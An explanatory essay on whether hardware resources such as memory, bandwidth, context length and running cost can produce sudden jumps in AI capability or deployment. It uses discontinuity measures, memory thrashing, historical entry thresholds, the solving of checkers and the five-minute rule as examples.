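# Can memory, bandwidth, context length or running cost cause sudden jumps in AI capability?

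## What counts as a resource threshold, and what counts as a jump?

Most forecasts of AI progress track training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Using the finished model also requires fast memory to hold it, room for the text it works on, links between the chips that share it, and money to keep it running. These resources tend to grow gradually, but one of them might reach a resource threshold, a level at which a system's usefulness changes much faster than the resource does. The question is whether such thresholds can make AI abilities, or the use of AI, change suddenly.

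A desktop computer is enough to produce a small example. *The VRAM Cliff*, from the technology website InventiveHQ, reports a test of a language model with 14 billion parameters (learned numbers, also called weights) on a PC with a graphics card. The model has 48 layers, and the PC works through all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The test started with every layer in the PC's ordinary memory, then moved them into the card's much faster memory eight at a time. The last column below is the reciprocal of the third.

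| Layers on the card | Card memory used (GB) | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 346 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 279 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 236 |
| 24 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 178 |
| 32 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 138 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 12.5 | 80 |
| 48 | 9.2 | 43.2 | 23 |

On these figures, an 8 GB card would run at about 12 tokens a second and a 10 GB card at 43. The last column shows a steadier change, with each batch of eight layers saving between 40 and 67 milliseconds. InventiveHQ calls the jump in speed a cliff, but the final batch raises speed so much only because it takes 57 milliseconds off a total that is already down to 80. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows the same pattern for a different model on a card too small to hold all of it, with running time falling in almost a straight line from 10.5 seconds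 to 4.1 as more layers stayed on the card.

There is probably a threshold here for someone waiting at a keyboard, but not for other uses. In *Capacity over TFLOPS*, Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model entirely from ordinary memory on two consumer machines, at 2.4 and 0.6 tokens per second, with waits of 18 and 85 seconds for the first token. They judge this unsuitable for conversation but suitable for summarising clinical records overnight. Whether a model runs when memory is short also depends on the software. *NeuroPrefetcher* (2026) tested twenty programs for running a 13.5 GiB model on a small computer with 11.9 GiB of usable memory. Only four worked, and the other sixteen could not run the model even though the computer was less than 2 GiB short.

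### What each resource does when a model answers

Training sets a model's parameters, and inference is running the trained model. Inference has two stages, which *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani, 2026) describes. In prefill, the machine processes the whole request at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the one before.

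Memory matters most during decode. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) explains that on a laptop, each decode step reads all of the model's weights from memory. Data centres run models on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, which come packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to *High-bandwidth memory*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, HBM's capacity determines which models fit, and its bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read them. When a model does not fit, the machine spends most of its time fetching weights. Sugiura and colleagues used standard software to run a model that needs over 60 GiB on a card with 32 GiB, and found that moving weights took about 98% of decode time.

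A developer can greatly increase a model's memory needs without much increasing the calculation per token. Many large models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion total parameters for the larger model and 5.1 billion active ones. The calculation per token depends on the active parameters, but memory has to hold all of them because the next token may use different ones.

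Context length draws on the same memory. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. The machine stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reread all the text for every new token. SemiAnalysis' *KV cache* notes that this cache grows with the length of the text and the number of requests in progress. *Breaking the Space Barrier* reports that one 4-billion-parameter model needs 32 KB per token. A context of 100,000 tokens then takes about 3.2 GB for each conversation, even though the model's design keeps the cache small. An operator with a fixed amount of memory has to choose between long contexts and many users.

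Interconnect bandwidth matters when a model is too big for one accelerator or runs more efficiently across several, because the chips then have to exchange data for every token. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators with links fast enough to serve one model almost as a single machine. SemiAnalysis' *NVL72* describes the best-known example, an NVIDIA rack that joins 72 accelerators. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, each accelerator in the Blackwell generation of these racks can send 900 GB per second to the others in its rack and about 50 GB per second over the network outside.

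Inference cost depends on all of the above, plus the price of the hardware and how many users share it. The same SemiAnalysis tests included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. On the older of two racks, serving it to a single user cost $18.72 per million tokens, at 74 tokens a second. With 4,096 requests running at once, the cost fell to 7 cents per million tokens, but each user got only 15 tokens a second. Anyone claiming that a model's running cost has crossed a threshold therefore needs to state the speed and the load.

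### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivers at once. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear.

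AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes the moment when a metric first rises above zero. For example, the first scooter of a given brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one. Measured in years of progress, that jump is infinite, but it is uninformative.

This measure is harder to meet in a fast-moving field. A sudden eightfold gain equals about thirty years of progress if the metric normally doubles every ten years, but only about three if it doubles every year, which is below the ten-year cut-off. Many AI trends are steep, so a resource threshold could matter a great deal to the people affected and still not count as a discontinuity by this standard.

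Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends heavily on what is measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph, which took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took over a week to cross. The cable was an enormous jump for a 140-character message, but anything longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

The choice of trend can matter just as much. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes, the best available record, fitted a hyperbola better. A hyperbola accelerates towards a vertical line, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

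Narrow metrics jump more easily than broad ones. AI Impacts expects miles per dollar to be more discontinuous for one brand of scooter than for scooters generally, and more discontinuous for scooters than for all forms of transport. The AI equivalent would be comparing the best test score from any model that runs on a 16 GB laptop with the best score from any model. A new well-compressed model may make the laptop record jump without changing the overall record.

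### Better systems and wider use

The laptop example mixes up capability jumps and deployment jumps. A capability jump is a sudden rise in what the best available system can do, while a deployment jump is a sudden rise in how many people use an existing ability or how much they use it. The desktop test above concerns only deployment, because anyone with a larger card could already run that 14-billion-parameter model at full speed, and much stronger models existed elsewhere.

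AI Impacts doubts that easy copying creates jumps by itself, even though a new AI system can run on a huge number of machines soon after it is finished. A new audio player can also be copied for free, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying amplifies a jump that has already happened. This seems right when each machine already had a slightly worse predecessor. But if a machine's memory could previously hold only a far weaker model, its owner may go from something barely useful to something good in one step. The gap is smaller for an owner who was already renting a better model over the internet.

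### Whether the jump is really about scaling

People who ask about memory or bandwidth often want to know whether a jump could happen "unrelated to model scaling", meaning without anyone training a bigger model. This condition is harder to apply than it looks because extra memory can do several things.

More memory or bandwidth can improve what an unchanged model can do, as on the desktop PC. It can also make a larger model practical to serve. SemiAnalysis mentions that NVIDIA's older Hopper chips struggle to serve the large Kimi K3 model. A company that replaces its Hopper chips may suddenly offer its customers much better answers, but the ability comes from K3's size and training, and the new chips only make the model practical to serve. Finally, more memory or faster links can let more chips work efficiently on one training run, which is ordinary scaling. Only the effect on an unchanged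 model is fully independent of scaling. The effect of serving a larger model is partly independent, because the model could be trained before it was practical to run. A forecaster who watches training compute might therefore predict the ability correctly but get the date wrong.

Changing the resource while holding the model fixed helps to separate these cases. If only speed, price or the number of users changes, the resource can have caused at most a deployment jump. If the same model now solves problems it could not solve before, the resource has raised ability. If little changes until someone loads a different model, the improvement is due largely to that model.

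Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran something close to this test. They took two models, with 122 and 397 billion parameters, that were too large for a 96 GB accelerator, and left 57% and 91% of their weights, respectively, in slower memory. Throughput fell to between 4% and 22% of what they would expect from models that fit. Scores hardly changed from those of the same models on a machine that could hold them. The differences were at most 1.2 points on a knowledge test and a coding test, and at most 6 points on a mathematics test with only 30 problems.

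That is fairly strong evidence that memory capacity alone changes a given model's speed but not its ability. But Yang and Armour limited the number of tokens per answer and set no deadline. A model running at 4% of normal speed produces 4% as many tokens in an hour, and the number of tokens affects what a model can solve. When they raised the limit for four models from 32,000 tokens to as many as 128,000, scores rose by 7 to 25 points on the mathematics test and by 6 to 21 on the coding test, while energy use was 1.1 to 6.1 times as high. One model went from last of the four to first in mathematics.

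*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, found that the benefit of a larger token budget depends on the task. When unchanged models were given far larger budgets than usual, average scores rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On a software engineering benchmark and a medical one, the gain was 0.3 points. The FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, part of the gain came from telling models whether an answer was right and letting them try again; without that help, the gain was 8 points. Still, cheaper or faster tokens can clearly give a fixed model some extra ability, and this is the main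 way a resource could produce a capability jump without scaling.

The test has limits in practice because new hardware seldom changes one resource at a time. SemiAnalysis compared two NVIDIA racks on the same DeepSeek model and found that the newer one produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per accelerator when each user received 27 tokens per second. It attributes the gain to the newer rack having 1.5 times as much memory, which made room for a more efficient way of dividing up the work. That explanation is plausible, but the newer chips also do low-precision arithmetic 1.5 times as fast, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory.

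Developers also shape their models to fit the hardware. OpenAI compressed most of the weights in its larger gpt-oss model to 4.25 bits each so that the model would fit on a single 80 GB accelerator. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs and found that milder compression, from 16 bits to 8, changed scores by a median of only 0.15 points, so it is reasonable to count the 8-bit copy as the same model. But a test that starts with a finished model will not show how memory limits influenced which models were built.

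## How can a steadily growing resource cause a sudden change?

On the desktop PC from the previous section, replacing an 8 GB graphics card with a 10 GB one would more than triple the speed of a 14-billion-parameter model. Several mechanisms can make a small change in a resource have such a large effect. They differ in how large a jump they can produce, and one makes progress look sudden even when there is no resource threshold.

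### Running out of fast memory

Computer engineers met a severe version of this problem in the 1960s. Their machines had a small, fast main memory and a large, slow disk or drum. The operating system moved blocks of data, called pages, between the two as programs needed them. Several programs shared the main memory to keep the processor busy. Loading more programs increased output up to a point. Past that point, the machine spent nearly all its time moving pages, and output collapsed. Engineers first called this "paging to death" and later "thrashing".

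The computer scientist Peter Denning worked out the cause in *Thrashing* (1968). His explanation starts from a program's working set, the pages it has used in its most recent stretch of running. Programs tend to keep using the same pages for a while, so the working set is a good guide to what a program needs next. While all the working sets fit in main memory, programs rarely need a page that is missing. When they no longer fit, each program pushes out pages that another is about to use and then has to fetch back.

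A missing page is very expensive. If a fraction p of memory accesses need a page from disk, then:

average access time = (1 − p) × t_memory + p × t_fault

*Beyond Physical Memory*, a chapter of Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau's operating systems textbook, uses 100 nanoseconds for a memory access and 10 milliseconds for a disk access, which is 100,000 times as long. Those figures give the following results.

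| Accesses that go to disk | Average access time | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 nanoseconds | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 110 nanoseconds | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 nanoseconds | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 microseconds | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 microseconds | 101 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 millisecond | 10,000 |

A machine that finds 99.9% of its data in memory still runs about 100 times slower than one that finds all of it there.

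The formula is linear in p, so the sudden change comes from how p depends on memory. The textbook's worst case is a program that cycles through 50 pages in a memory with room for 49. If the operating system makes room by discarding the page that has gone unused the longest, it always discards the page the program needs next. Being one page short then raises p from almost 0 to 1, and the program runs 100,000 times slower. Discarding pages at random would make the slowdown less severe, so its size depends partly on software.

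Denning calculated how much one extra program can slow a computer. Let m be the chance that an access needs a missing page, and T the wait for that page, counted in memory accesses. Each program then keeps a processor busy for a fraction 1/(1 + mT) of the time. Suppose that ten programs exactly fill the memory, m is 1 in 10,000, and T is 10,000, which Denning considered typical of the fastest rotating storage of the day. Each program is then busy half the time, and together they occupy five processors. An eleventh program of the same size displaces one eleventh of every program's pages, so m rises to about 1 in 11. Each program is now busy about one nine-hundredth of the time, and all eleven together occupy about one hundredth of a processor. This probably overstates the collapse, because it assumes that a program is as likely to need a displaced page as any other, and Denning calls such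 averages an approximation. But real machines failed this way. In *Before Memory Was Virtual*, Denning (1996) recalls that nobody knew how to calculate the critical number of programs, which changed with the workload.

The solution was to run a program only when its whole working set fit in memory, and to make the others wait. This kept machines from crossing the threshold, though the threshold still existed.

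Companies that run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) now face a milder version of this problem. An agent's KV cache grows as it works. While the agent waits for a tool to respond, the serving software may discard its cache to make room for another agent's, and must rebuild it later. In *CONCUR*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced a large deployment of such agents. At first the software found nearly 90% of what it looked for in the cache. As the contexts grew, that share collapsed, and rebuilding discarded caches took up 49% of the total running time. Adding agents at this stage lowered the total output. Limiting how many agents ran at once, as operators had done with programs decades earlier, raised output by up to 4.1 times on one model and 1.9 times on another. *KAIROS* (2026) reports that thrashing reduced the rate at which agents finished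 their work by 42% to 44%.

These slowdowns are roughly twofold to fourfold, much smaller than the hundredfold slowdown in the table. Denning's formula suggests that this is because the slowdown depends on T, the time it takes to retrieve missing data. According to *Working Set Analytics* (Denning, 2021), main memory was about 10,000 times faster than disk in 1960 and is about a million times faster today. The gap between a graphics card's memory and a PC's ordinary memory is much smaller. On the desktop PC, the model ran only 15 times slower with all its layers in ordinary memory than with all of them on the card. That test also kept each layer in a fixed place, which avoids the problem with the 50-page loop.

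### Entry thresholds

Adding the missing memory reverses a collapse, but it only restores the speed the machine would have had without the shortage. An entry threshold is a minimum that a technology must reach on one measure before its performance on another counts. Crossing it can do more than restore lost performance, because improvements can build up unseen while the technology is below the minimum.

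Grace gives the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic as an example. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Planes improved more quickly, but in 1903 they flew only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Instead, planes got faster for sixteen more years before one had the range to compete. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the record liner. Flying in stages didn't really remove the need for range, since the first such crossing, a few weeks earlier, took more than ten days.

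A short formula gives the size of such a jump in years. If a measure grows at a steady rate r, then after t years it stands at its old level times e^(rt). Setting this equal to the new level and solving for t gives:

years of progress = ln(new level ÷ old level) ÷ r

If liners were getting faster by 1% a year, a fourfold increase in speed would take ln 4 ÷ 0.01, or about 139 years. The liner record was ten years old by 1919, so the flight was about 129 years ahead of the trend.

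AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the same jump at 351 years. The two figures differ because they assume trends of different shapes. Liner records rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year on a straight line. The bomber averaged 106 knots, 80 more than the 1909 record. At the liners' rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about 361 years, and subtracting the ten years that had already passed gives 351. Both figures exceed the 100 years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a large discontinuity.

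The formula also shows how the jump built up. Planes went from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to the bomber's 122 in 1919, a gain of about 9% a year, while liners gained the assumed 1%. Each year that planes lacked the necessary range therefore added nearly eight years to the eventual jump. The additions over those 16 years, plus the six-year lead that the Wright brothers' plane would have had, come to about 130 years. If range had not mattered, planes would have pulled away from ships gradually, and the speed record would have started to climb faster without a jump.

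The first intercontinental missile fits the same pattern, but its range also depended on its speed. Range and speed had been separate measures for planes, though they improved together. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to be going very fast to get far. Grace estimates that crossing even the narrowest part of the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, more than twenty times the fastest crossing on record before the missile, which was 288 knots by a Lockheed Constellation airliner in 1945. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots and cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

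AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates this jump at around 500 years of progress, but that figure also depends on the trend assumed. Plane speed records rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 in 1945, or about 3.8% a year if the growth was exponential. On that trend, the missile was about 80 years ahead. The jump is very large on any reasonable reading, but its size in years is much less certain than the change in speed.

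Grace asks whether many jumps arise this way and leaves the question open. AI Impacts searched for discontinuous cases, so finding two does not show that the pattern is common. In AI, an entry threshold might be the speed needed for live conversation. A model that runs at one or two tokens per second on a laptop could get much better for years and still be too slow for conversation. When laptops became fast enough, their owners would get all the improvement at once.

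### The scarcest resource

Many systems need several inputs in fixed proportions, and whichever is scarcest limits the output. The other inputs sit partly idle.

*TripleKV* (2026) describes a test in which one accelerator served many AI agents. After loading the model, it had 32 GiB left for KV caches. Twenty agents needed 127 GiB between them, or about 6.4 GiB each, so only about five average caches fitted at a time. The accelerator ran between four and nine requests at once, no matter how many agents were active. Suppose that its processor could have handled twelve (an invented figure). More memory would then have had these effects:

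| Memory for caches (GiB) | Requests that fit in memory | Requests the processor can handle | Requests running at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 64 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 96 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 128 | 20 | 12 | 12 |

Output rises in proportion to memory up to about 76 GiB and then levels off, which makes a kink in the graph. An operator who went straight from 32 to 128 GiB would see a sudden step, but only to 2.4 times the output for four times the memory. The gap between the scarcest input and the next scarcest limits the size of the step.

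In this model, output never rises suddenly if each input grows at its own constant rate. A scarce input that grows quickly will eventually overtake one that grows slowly, and the slower one then limits output. Growth in output can therefore slow down but not speed up. Output jumps only if the scarce input itself increases suddenly, as when a new chip has several times the memory of the old one.

Denning gives a real example of such a step from Carnegie Mellon University, where engineers running an IBM computer used a faster kind of backing storage in place of a drum. This cut the time to fetch a page from 10 milliseconds to 1, and the machine got through about ten times as much work. The processor was the same, so it can't have been busy for more than about a tenth of the time before the change. Idle capacity like this is an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a new method or system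 can exploit at once.

The scarcest-resource model also helps explain why throughput collapses during thrashing instead of levelling off. In 1975 Denning and colleagues showed that the sudden drop happens when the paging disk reaches its limit. Until then, the processor limits how many jobs the machine can finish. Afterwards the disk does, and that limit keeps falling because each additional program makes the disk scarcer by causing more page faults per job.

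*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* applies similar reasoning to the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that matches people in all areas. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, a jump occurs only when a system with slightly too little computing power is far less capable than one with enough. If software comes last, there may already be enough spare hardware to make many copies of the new system or to run it very fast. The last piece of software might also be a "missing gear", without which the other parts achieve little. One example is a computer emulation of a whole brain, since a 99% complete emulation would presumably have far less than 99% of the ability.

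The missing-gear case allows a much larger jump than the accelerator example because output stays near zero until the part arrives. But the argument depends on AI working that way, and brain emulation doesn't exist. Memory does not usually behave like a missing gear for an AI model. The desktop PC could still run its model, though slowly, with almost none of it on the card.

### Long tasks

Progress can also look sudden without a threshold in any resource. Suppose a task has n steps and every one has to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes the task with probability p^n. For a task of 100 steps, raising p from 98% to 99.5% raises the success rate from 13% to 61%.

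Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to calculate the longest task that a model can complete with a given success rate s. The length is ln s ÷ ln p steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. For a 50% success rate and a small error rate per step, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) connects this result to training compute. Error rates typically fall as a power of compute, and compute has been growing exponentially, so error rates fall exponentially over time and task length grows exponentially.

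In the table below, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Errors per step | Longest task at 50% success (steps) | Success on a 100-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 8 | 0.02% |
| 4% | 17 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 34 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 78% |

If each halving of the error rate takes a year, the error rate and the task length follow their usual trends throughout. Someone who watches only the 100-step task sees almost no improvement in the first year, then sees the success rate rise from under 2% to 61% over the next three. If a new chip went on sale during those three years, people could easily mistake it for the cause.

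Real models do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and asked them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they could not reason before answering, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 steps without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, the chance would have been 86%. The models got less accurate as they went along, partly because their earlier mistakes led to new ones. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors.

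On other tasks, success falls with length, as the formula predicts, but more slowly. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tested models on operating phone apps. GPT-5 completed 44% of tasks that needed up to five steps, 31% of those with six to ten, and 14% of longer ones. If the short tasks averaged three steps and the middle group eight, constant reliability per step would give the middle group a score of only 11%. Perhaps the models sometimes recovered from mistakes, or some short tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

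Resources can still matter here, because reasoning takes tokens. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, when answering directly, could not complete even four steps in a single reply, while R1, the version trained to reason first, completed more than 100. Lower running costs could therefore let a model do longer tasks.

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by measuring errors per step, or task length, instead of the pass rate on one long task. If the error rate keeps falling at its usual pace while the pass rate jumps, a resource threshold isn't needed to explain the jump. If the error rate suddenly drops when an unchanged model gets more memory or a bigger token budget, the resource probably caused the change.

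### Conditions for a visible jump

A resource threshold can cause a jump that shows up in the record only if usefulness changes sharply near the threshold. The change is far sharper when data spills from memory to disk than when it spills from a graphics card to ordinary memory.

The threshold also has to be the same for most of the people or systems involved. The Atlantic was equally wide for every plane, so a single flight could change the record. If some users need an AI model twice as fast and others need it ten times as fast, they will start using it at different times and total use will rise more smoothly.

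Finally, the new technology has to improve a lot before it crosses the threshold. This takes time, and investors have a reason to remove an obstacle when they can see a lot of value behind it. The new technology must also improve much faster than the old one, which is harder when the whole field is improving quickly. Planes gained nearly eight years on ships for each year they were delayed. Suppose instead that the established way of using AI improves by 50% a year, and that a rival held back by a lack of memory improves by 100%. If they start level and the rival is delayed by three years, it arrives about 2.4 times as good as the established system, which puts it only about two years ahead of the old trend.

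## Have such thresholds caused jumps in the history of computing?

The clearest entry thresholds so far have involved planes and missiles, but computing has candidates too. Computing records often include the amount of memory, the price and the date, which makes it easier to see what else changed at the same time.

### Solving checkers

In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta, led by Jonathan Schaeffer, proved that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The project began in 1989 and was paused from 1997 to 2001. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007), Schaeffer suspended it because he thought there wasn't enough computing power or memory available to continue. That makes checkers a good candidate for a resource threshold.

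The game starts with 24 pieces and has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to check one by one, so the team worked from both ends. One program worked backwards from finished games, recording whether each position with only a few pieces left was a win, a loss or a draw. Another searched forwards from the opening moves and could stop as soon as it reached a position in this endgame database. A larger database shortened the forward search, but each extra piece multiplied the number of positions by roughly ten, from 406 billion with eight pieces to 4 trillion with nine and 35 trillion with ten.

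Memory was already a problem at eight pieces. Lake, Schaeffer and Lu, in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*, calculated that handling all the eight-piece positions at once would take over 100 GB. In the early 1990s, 32 MB was a lot. But captured pieces never return and ordinary checkers only move forwards, so the team could solve the positions in small groups, in an order where each group depended only on earlier ones. This cut the requirement to under 500 MB. By keeping most of each group on disk, the program could manage with 2 to 8 MB of buffers, so the shortage of memory slowed the work but did not prevent it.

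In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) wrote that the nine-piece database needed more computing and storage than they had, though they thought the game might be solved in the near future. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* lists this first attempt as unsuccessful.

The team restarted in 2001 and took a month to rebuild databases that had originally taken seven years. The table compares the two efforts, using figures from IEEE Spectrum and *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004).

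| | Up to eight pieces | Up to ten pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1989 to the mid-1990s | 2001 to 2005 |
| Positions solved | 444 billion | 39 trillion |
| Size after compression | 5.6 GB | 237 GB |
| Memory in one computer | 32 MB was a lot | Mostly 1 to 4 GB |
| Disk space | 1 GB disks were new and expensive | Over 1 TB for intermediate results |

The extra memory helped. The new program set aside 200 MB for parts of the database, six times the total memory of a good machine a decade earlier, and needed to read from the disk for only about one lookup in 500. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the processor, rather than the disk, now limited the speed of some parts of the calculation.

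But almost everything else had changed too. Processors had improved more than disks, so disk speed now limited other parts of the calculation. The largest group contained 104 billion positions, but the old program used 32-bit numbers, which only go up to about 4.3 billion. The team switched to 64-bit numbers, although it could also have split the groups further, as two other programmers had done. A new compression method reduced the most important ten-piece positions, those with five pieces on each side, to 125 GB. The team had expected the old method to need 400 GB.

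The forward search was also new. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues write in *Solving Checkers* that they combined a quick estimate of who is winning with a slower search for a proof because neither standard method worked well enough alone. They chose their proof search partly because it used less memory, which left more room for the database. Memory was therefore one of several limits, and the history does not show that it was the decisive one.

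Progress was also steadier than the stop and restart suggest. The ten-piece database contained 88 times as many solved positions as the eight-piece one. The team finished the eight-piece database between 1993 and 1996 (its accounts differ) and the ten-piece one in 2005, so the number of solved positions doubled every 17 to 22 months on average. That is about what one would expect from the general improvement in computers over those years.

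The sudden change was in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the team reached that answer in stages. It solved its first opening in 2005, and the full proof required solving 19 openings. Programs' ability to play checkers hardly changed. The team's program, Chinook, had become world champion in 1994, and by the time of the 2004 paper at least five programs were better than any human. Schaeffer and colleagues say that programs did not need the ten-piece database to play better.

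Smaller databases had helped Chinook's play, again in combination with other improvements. In a 1990 game against the human champion, Marion Tinsley, Chinook made a losing move early. Tinsley immediately said that Chinook would regret the move, and the program resigned on move 36. By 1996 it could prove that the move lost. Its databases had grown from six pieces to eight, and it was searching further ahead.

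### The five-minute rule

The checkers team needed a fixed amount of data, but most computer users can choose how much to keep in memory based on cost. In *The 5 Minute Rule for Trading Memory for Disc Accesses*, Gray and Putzolu (1985) calculated when keeping data in memory costs less than reading it from disk, for the business computers sold by their employer, Tandem.

Let M be the price of a byte of memory, B the size of a record in bytes, and A the price of enough disk equipment to handle one access per second. Keeping the record in memory costs M × B. If a program uses the record once every T seconds, keeping it in memory saves 1/T disk accesses per second, which are worth A/T. The two amounts are equal when:

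T = A ÷ (M × B)

A Tandem disk cost about $15,000 and could handle 15 accesses per second, so each access per second cost $1,000, plus another $1,000 for the processor time and connections it needed. Memory cost $5 per kilobyte. For a 1 KB record, T was therefore 2,000 ÷ 5, or 400 seconds, which Gray and Putzolu rounded to five minutes. Keeping a record in memory was cheaper if programs used it more than once every five minutes, and keeping it on disk was cheaper if they used it less often.

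Memory then became cheaper much faster than disk accesses did. The table applies the formula to a 4 KB page at typical prices.

| Year | Memory, per MB | One disk access per second | Break-even time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | $5,000 | $2,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1997 | $15 | $31 | 9 minutes |
| 2007 | $0.047 | $0.96 | 1.5 hours |
| 2018 | $0.005 | $0.25 | 3.5 hours |

Only the first row includes the processor and connections. Over 33 years, memory became about a million times cheaper and disk accesses about 8,000 times cheaper, so the break-even time for a given page size rose about 125-fold. In practice it stayed near five minutes for a while because programs moved to larger pages, and doubling the page size halves the time. At 1997 prices, an 8 KB page broke even at about four and a half minutes, and *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* (1997) still recommended keeping randomly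 accessed pages in memory for five minutes.

The threshold is sharp for any one record but makes little difference to a whole system. Some records are in use all the time and others hardly ever, so a fall in the price of memory moves only a few of them across it. Gray and Putzolu describe a customer who wanted to keep a 500 MB database in memory. Keeping it on disk was about $1 million cheaper and still met the customer's limit of one second per transaction, averaging about 0.3 seconds compared with 0.15 in memory. Gray and Putzolu assumed that 80% of accesses go to 20% of the data, and that the same holds within that 20%, so 64% of accesses go to 4% of the data. Keeping that 4% in memory and the rest on disk was cheaper still, because the memory cost $120,000 and saved $390,000 on disks.

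Gray and Putzolu did not apply the rule to personal computers, partly because a PC typically had either one hard disk or none. A company with 40 disks could remove a few and buy some memory instead, but a PC owner could not buy a fraction of a disk. Hardware that comes in large units can turn a smooth trade-off into a step for a small buyer.

A change of technology can do the same. At 2018 prices, replacing a hard disk with a solid-state drive, which stores data on flash chips, cut the break-even time for a 4 KB page about 40-fold, from about 3.5 hours to five minutes. In 2007, the same switch would have cut it only sixfold, from 1.5 hours to 15 minutes, so the gap between the two technologies had widened over more than a decade.

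In *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later*, Zhang, Mailthody and colleagues (2025) expect the break-even time to fall to seconds with a coming generation of flash drives. For 512-byte blocks, they calculate 34 seconds on an ordinary server and 5 seconds on one where a graphics processor handles the requests. These figures come from a model of how the drives work and what they cost to make, not from market prices, and most of the researchers work for NVIDIA or for ScaleFlux, which makes such drives. In their model, a bottleneck in one component can also limit the benefit of improving another. When the processor could handle only 40 million requests per second, the break-even time for 512-byte blocks was 83 seconds. Raising that limit to 100 million cut the time to 47 seconds. The same upgrade made almost no difference for 4 KB blocks, because the drives were already the limit.

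### AlexNet

Memory also limited AlexNet, a well-known neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each. They wrote that this limited the network's size, and that their 1.2 million training images were enough to train a network too big for one card. They therefore put half of the network on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

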